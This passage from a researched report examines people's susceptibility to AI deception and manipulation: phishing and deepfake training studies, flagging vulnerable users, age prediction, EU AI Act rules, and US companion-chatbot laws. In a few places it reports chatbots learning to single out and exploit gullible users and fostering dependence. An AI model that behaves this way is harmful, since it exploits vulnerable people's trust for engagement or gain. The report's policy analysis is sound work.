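The illustrated tips raised the share of fakes caught by 13 points, but 9 of those points seem to come from a greater readiness to call any image fake. With the same rise in d′ (the ability to tell real images from fakes) but no change in c (the bias toward one answer), people would have caught about 65% of the fakes, a gain of 4 points.

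When fakes are rare, that readiness causes more errors than it prevents. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 images are fake. At the rates in the table, someone who has seen the illustrated tips catches 1.3 more fakes than someone who hasn't, but wrongly rejects 39 more real images. Geissler and colleagues conclude that the tips did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their test was inconclusive. It allowed for anything from a 1-point gain in accuracy on real images to a 9-point loss. If the rise in rejected real images was due to chance, more of the tips' benefit came from a better ability to tell fake images from real ones.

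After two weeks, the group with illustrated tips still caught more fakes than the group without a lesson (68% against 64%), but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Each group had only about 30 people aged 55 or over, too few to tell whether the tips help older people as much as younger ones.

AI-generated faces are harder to spot, and a lesson may raise most people's accuracy only to the level of guessing. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* tested a five-minute lesson on the visible flaws in these faces, which included practice with feedback. Separate groups took the test with and without the lesson.

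| | Synthetic faces caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers, no lesson | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary viewers, after lesson | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers, no lesson | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, after lesson | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Trained ordinary viewers caught 51% of fakes instead of 31%, but their d′ of about zero means that they also called about half of the real faces synthetic. The lesson stopped them from finding synthetic faces more real than photographs, but they still could not tell the two apart better than chance. The d′ and c of super-recognisers suggest that, after training, they caught many more fakes while rejecting about the same share of real faces as before.

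A second experiment showed a real face and a synthetic one side by side, so being more suspicious of every face couldn't improve accuracy. Ordinary viewers were right 48% of the time with the lesson and 42% without it, compared with 64% and 54% for super-recognisers. Training improved judgement in both groups, but only super-recognisers ended up better than chance. An organisation that checks identity photos might benefit from selecting super-recognisers and training them. The lesson gives other people little protection, and it will become less useful as image generators stop making visible mistakes.

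The researchers did not test how long the improvement lasts, though they cite another training study in which the benefit lasted at least 20 days.

### Phishing training at work

Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this training at UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system. The study sent 19,789 employees about one test email a month each for eight months in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

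Trained employees had a click rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about changes to holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked on at least one email.

A reduction of this size does little to protect an organisation. The average click rate in the control group was about 14%. If an attacker emails 20 employees once each, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 95% at a 14% click rate and 92% at a 12% rate. One person protecting their own savings benefits more, because their risk falls by roughly an eighth.

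More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson, which asked them questions about an example email, later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who started one and didn't finish. Ho and colleagues think the interactive lessons may teach something, because finishing a page of plain advice brought no such benefit. But employees chose whether to finish, and answering all the questions takes more patience than scrolling to the end of a page. Patient people may also read their emails more carefully.

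The hospital's compulsory annual security course didn't seem to help either. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

This trial recorded only responses to phishing, so nobody can calculate d′ from it. The trained employees may have become slightly better at recognising phishing, or just warier of all links, including real ones about patients. The emails also weren't written by AI to fit each recipient, and lessons based on standard examples may help even less against emails tailored in that way.

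Showing the lesson only to people who click misses others who will click on a later email. About 10% of recipients clicked on a typical test email, so the other 90% got no lesson from it, and hundreds of people who had avoided seven test emails clicked on the eighth. Workplace training also misses retired people, who report some of the largest losses to fraud.

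## Deployment choices that protect susceptible people

Warnings and training rely on people to protect themselves. Developers can also change how a chatbot treats its users, and lawmakers can require them to. Either way, someone has to decide whether to protect all users equally or give more protection to those who seem vulnerable.

### Protecting everyone or protecting some

The best argument for protecting everyone is that nobody knows in advance who will need protection. Age, education and trust in AI are weak or inconsistent predictors of whom an AI persuades, and someone who is usually hard to fool may be easy to fool in the week after a bereavement. Galli and Novelli argue that all interaction between people and AI involves some vulnerability, and that the degree depends partly on design. If so, it makes sense to improve the design for everyone. Uniform protection also requires no data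 about users and doesn't make adults prove their age.

Many protections burden people who don't need them, which is an argument for targeting them at people who do. A chatbot that ends conversations after an hour, refuses to write a love scene or alerts a relative to worrying messages would help some users and annoy the rest. If everyone had the same settings, developers would probably weaken them until most people tolerated them, which could leave vulnerable people with too little protection. Severe vulnerability also seems rare. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found signs of it in about 1 in 300 conversations with Claude.

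### The base-rate problem

Targeting requires a way to find vulnerable users. Suppose that 5% of users are vulnerable, and that a classifier (a program that sorts users into groups) catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Per 1,000 users:

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

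The classifier flags 13.5% of users, and only three in ten of those are vulnerable. In general, if π is the share of users who are vulnerable, H the share of them that the classifier catches and F the share of other users it wrongly flags,

P(vulnerable if flagged) = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

Most flags are wrong because vulnerable users are outnumbered 19 to 1 by other users, even though the classifier is quite good, with a d′ of about 2.1. Changing its cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Catching 95% of vulnerable users would mean flagging about 35% of all users, and only one in seven of those flagged would be vulnerable. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier would have to miss about 40% of vulnerable users.

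How much these errors matter depends on how much the protection helps vulnerable people and burdens others. Compared with doing nothing, targeting helps 40 vulnerable people and burdens 95 others, so it is worthwhile if the benefit to each vulnerable person is more than 2.4 times the burden on each of the others (95 ÷ 40). Extending the protection to everyone helps 10 more vulnerable people but burdens 855 more others, so the extension is worthwhile only if the benefit is more than 85 times the burden.

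A refusal to encourage suicide easily passes that test because it takes almost nothing away from other users. A strict time limit probably doesn't, so it is a better candidate for applying only to susceptible users. This calculation leaves out the downsides of running the classifier, including the personal information it needs.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI uses a system, announced in January 2026, that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 (*Our approach to age prediction* (2026)). The company says this also lets it "treat adults like adults". The system bases its estimate on how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and any age they have stated (Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*). Adults mistaken for minors can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking service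 (Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026)).

Since August 2026, users whom the system judges to be under 18, or who say that they are 13 to 17, automatically get a separate version described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Its rules and features cover several of the risks to young people:

- **Attachment.** OpenAI's rules tell the chatbot to avoid romantic talk, not to make teenagers depend on it emotionally, and not to suggest that it is conscious or feels anything. Teenagers can personalise it with colours and voices, within limits meant to keep it from seeming like a human relationship.
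- **Disclosure and time.** The product repeatedly identifies itself as AI and suggests breaks. Parents with a linked account can set hours when it is unavailable.
- **Distress.** Parents with a linked account get an alert in some high-risk situations, and OpenAI is adding alerts about eating disorders.
- **Private material.** A reminder warns teenagers before they upload sensitive images.

These measures address several steps in the proposed explanation of how chatbots reinforce false beliefs, especially growing dependence and withdrawal from other people. But OpenAI's announcement includes no results on whether they reduce dependence, and no error rates for the age estimate. Because this version is applied automatically by age and not by signs of risk, an isolated 45-year-old who talks to ChatGPT all evening doesn't get it automatically. Yet in the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, older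 adults tended to become more dependent than younger ones.

### Privacy, paternalism and misuse

Estimating age is intrusive, and estimating vulnerability would be much more so. To flag people with early dementia or a delusion, a developer would have to infer something close to a medical diagnosis from their conversations. Most of the people flagged would be healthy, and some would have to provide more personal information to prove they were healthy.

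A vulnerability score is also useful to manipulators. In the example above, flagged users are six times as likely to be vulnerable as the average user, so a stolen list of them would help a scammer choose whom to call. The company that holds the scores also has a reason to misuse them, since users who can't stay away are more likely to buy a subscription. And a chatbot that can see the score could learn to exploit it. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings identified the gullible 2% from hints in their descriptions, and an explicit "vulnerable" label would be easier to learn from. A developer can reduce these risks by storing only which protections are switched on, and by not using that information for advertising or training.

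In a 2025 dispute over paternalism, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's chatbots, because he was concerned that its broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that it targeted erotica and addictive design and would still have allowed educational tools, as Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports. Both sides accepted that children need special treatment. Whether adults need it is contentious, because a competent adult may knowingly prefer a flattering companion to no company.

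An upper age limit could replace a vulnerability score, but only crudely. Age was only weakly related to how well people spotted synthetic media in Cooke and colleagues' study, and older voters in Poland were harder for a chatbot to persuade than younger ones. Restricting everyone over 70 would therefore burden many capable people and miss many susceptible younger ones.

Letting people opt in to protection, such as a delay on large payments or an alert to a relative, avoids insulting them. But people who don't realise they are susceptible won't sign up, and in one of the phishing experiments older users were less aware of their own susceptibility.

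### What the EU prohibits

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some exploitation of vulnerable people. The ban, in Article 5(1)(b), has applied since 2 February 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
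2. The system "exploits any of the vulnerabilities" that a person or specific group has "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation".
3. The exploitation has "the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting the behaviour" of someone with such a vulnerability.
4. The distorted behaviour "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm to them or another person.

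The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An exploitative effect is enough to break the rule, so a chatbot that learned in training to treat gullible users differently could break it even if its developer never intended that.

The second condition excludes many of the people clinicians worry about. The Commission says loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. It describes disability as a long-term impairment, so a first manic episode might not qualify as one. Article 5(1)(a), which bans subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques, may protect these people, but it also requires that the technique appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision.

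Galli and Novelli would interpret "specific social situation" more broadly, to include the vulnerability that comes from interacting with an AI. The Act's recitals lend this some support, since they tie the vulnerability of migrants, for example, to dependence on the decisions of public authorities (Oxford University Press blog, 2024). Someone who depends emotionally on a companion chatbot is in a comparable position, though the Commission's guidelines don't interpret the phrase that broadly.

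### What counts as significant harm

The Act doesn't define significant harm. The Commission's guidelines say that it can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and that regulators should judge each case by several factors:

- how severe and intense the harm is, including any build-up over time
- how many people it affects
- how vulnerable they are
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible

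Bruises and temporary discomfort are not normally significant harms, but a harm that is minor for most adults may be significant for a child. The harm must be reasonably likely, even if it hasn't happened yet, and must have a plausible causal link to the exploitation. The provider is not responsible for outside causes that it could not foresee.

Under the guidelines, for example, a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, would break the rule. So would a system that aims deceptive offers at older people with reduced cognitive capacity and is likely to cost them a lot of money. Ordinary learning apps and assistive robots would not break it. A bank may use a customer's age or economic situation to protect and support them if it complies with other laws, including those against discrimination.

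A companion chatbot may be illegal if it makes users emotionally dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour. A humanlike and engaging chatbot is allowed if serious harm or unhealthy attachment is unlikely. A regulator would therefore need evidence about likely consequences, but most studies of dependence so far are too weak to show what caused it.

The threshold also limits the ban's use against frauds that take little from each victim. The effect on each individual has to be significant, so the ban might not cover a scheme that took $20 from each of a million people. EU consumer law has no such threshold and could still apply.

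### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act protect everybody. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet this marking requirement. Organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes must label them visibly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

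The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept the duty to inform users (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)).

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on this general duty (2026), the test is whether an average member of the audience the provider can reasonably expect would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. If that audience is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider must assume that the average person is less informed and observant. A provider of a public chatbot therefore can't skip the notice just because most adults would recognise a machine. The same standard applies to all users, so nobody has to identify which ones are vulnerable.

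The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) says that one prominent notice is usually enough, but that reminders are likely to be necessary for vulnerable users, AI companions and riskier subjects such as financial advice. The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026, but it will apply only after formal adoption.

The experiments on labels suggest that these notices may do little against persuasion unless they also disclose the chatbot's goal. The draft guidelines only partly address this. Under them, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as bookings and negotiations, should disclose whom they are acting for. That could help someone who gets a call from a company's AI sales agent, but fraudsters will have their agents lie.

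### US laws on companion chatbots

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve US state laws on companion chatbots passed by September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and require providers to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. All except New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors.

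New York and California have since passed further laws for minors. The table shows, for some of the laws, which protections apply to all users and which apply only to minors.

| Law | In force from | For every user | Extra for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | 5 November 2025 | AI disclosure, repeated every three hours; crisis referrals | None |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | AI disclosure; crisis referrals | Safeguards if the operator knows that the user is a minor |
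| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | As in New York, plus no claiming to be human | Limits on manipulative techniques |
| New York, second law | 1 January 2027 | Age checks | Ban on 12 categories of unsafe features |

The dates come from Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists six states that require chatbots to remind all users every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Few people may see this reminder, since even the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged under half an hour a day. It will mostly reach people who talk for hours at a stretch. They may well need it more, but they probably already know they are talking to an AI.

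Crisis procedures respond to what someone has just written, so they can help a person in danger without permanently labeling them. They work only if the chatbot responds well, and in the chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots often didn't. Oregon's law goes further than most by requiring additional intervention, based on clinical best practices, if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral.

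Washington's law also restricts attempts to solicit gifts or in-app purchases from minors by presenting the spending as necessary to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The same tactic, which resembles a romance scam, could work on lonely adults, but this restriction doesn't cover them. Oregon and Washington let individuals sue providers for damages, Orrick notes, so enforcement there doesn't depend entirely on the state.

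A duty that begins only when a company knows that a user is a minor gives the company a reason not to find out. California's newer law, SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, largely removes that incentive. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*). The bills Newsom signed that day also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

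Companies will presumably choose whichever option costs them less, which may not be the better one for users. If they choose age checks, adults lose some privacy. New York's second law limits that loss by requiring providers to offer at least one way to prove age without government identification and to delete the age data afterwards.

### Whose susceptibility gets tested before release

Before releasing a model, developers can test whether it manipulates people, but the results apply only to the kinds of people tested. The Google DeepMind study, for example, sampled crowd workers from three countries, which left out minors, people in most countries, and nearly everyone too old, ill or unfamiliar with computers to do paid tasks online.

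Testing a model on too few vulnerable people can make it look safer than it is. Suppose a manipulative tactic works on 30% of vulnerable people and 2% of everyone else, and vulnerable people make up 5% of users but only 1% of the test sample. Among 1,000 real users, the tactic would work on 34, of whom 15 are vulnerable. Among 1,000 test participants, it would work on about 23, of whom 3 are vulnerable. The test would underestimate the overall effect by a third and barely show that nearly half of the real victims come from one small group. Recruiting more participants in the same way wouldn't correct these errors.

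A better test would recruit a fixed number of people from each susceptible group, such as people over 80, people with mild cognitive impairment, people who are very isolated and speakers of each major language the product supports. Researchers need about 290 people with the chatbot and 290 without it in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the chatbot raises the rate of a harmful choice from 20% to 30%. A study with about 10,000 participants, like DeepMind's, could therefore cover 17 groups. Showing that the chatbot's effect is 10 points larger in one group than in another takes about twice as many people in each group.

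The developer can then estimate the effect among its actual users by weighting each group's result:

overall effect = sum over groups of (share of users in the group × effect in the group)

It should also publish the result for each group, because a low average can hide serious harm to a few people. Recruitment would have to go through clinics, community centres and phone calls as well as websites, which costs more.

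Testing children is harder, because nobody should try to manipulate them into something harmful. Researchers could instead try to influence trivial choices, such as which of two imaginary games to play, with parents' consent and an explanation afterwards. OpenAI has begun to publish tests of how its models handle difficult cases involving under-18s, on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. These tests can catch a dangerous answer without exposing a child to it, but they can't show how a 14-year-old would respond to a persuasive one. Simulated teenagers wouldn't show that either, because a chatbot can behave quite differently with simulated people than with real ones, as it did in the DeepMind study.

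A company might prefer not to know that its chatbot exploits people with dementia, since it would then have to act. But ignorance is a risky defence under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, which apply an objective test of what a provider could reasonably have foreseen.
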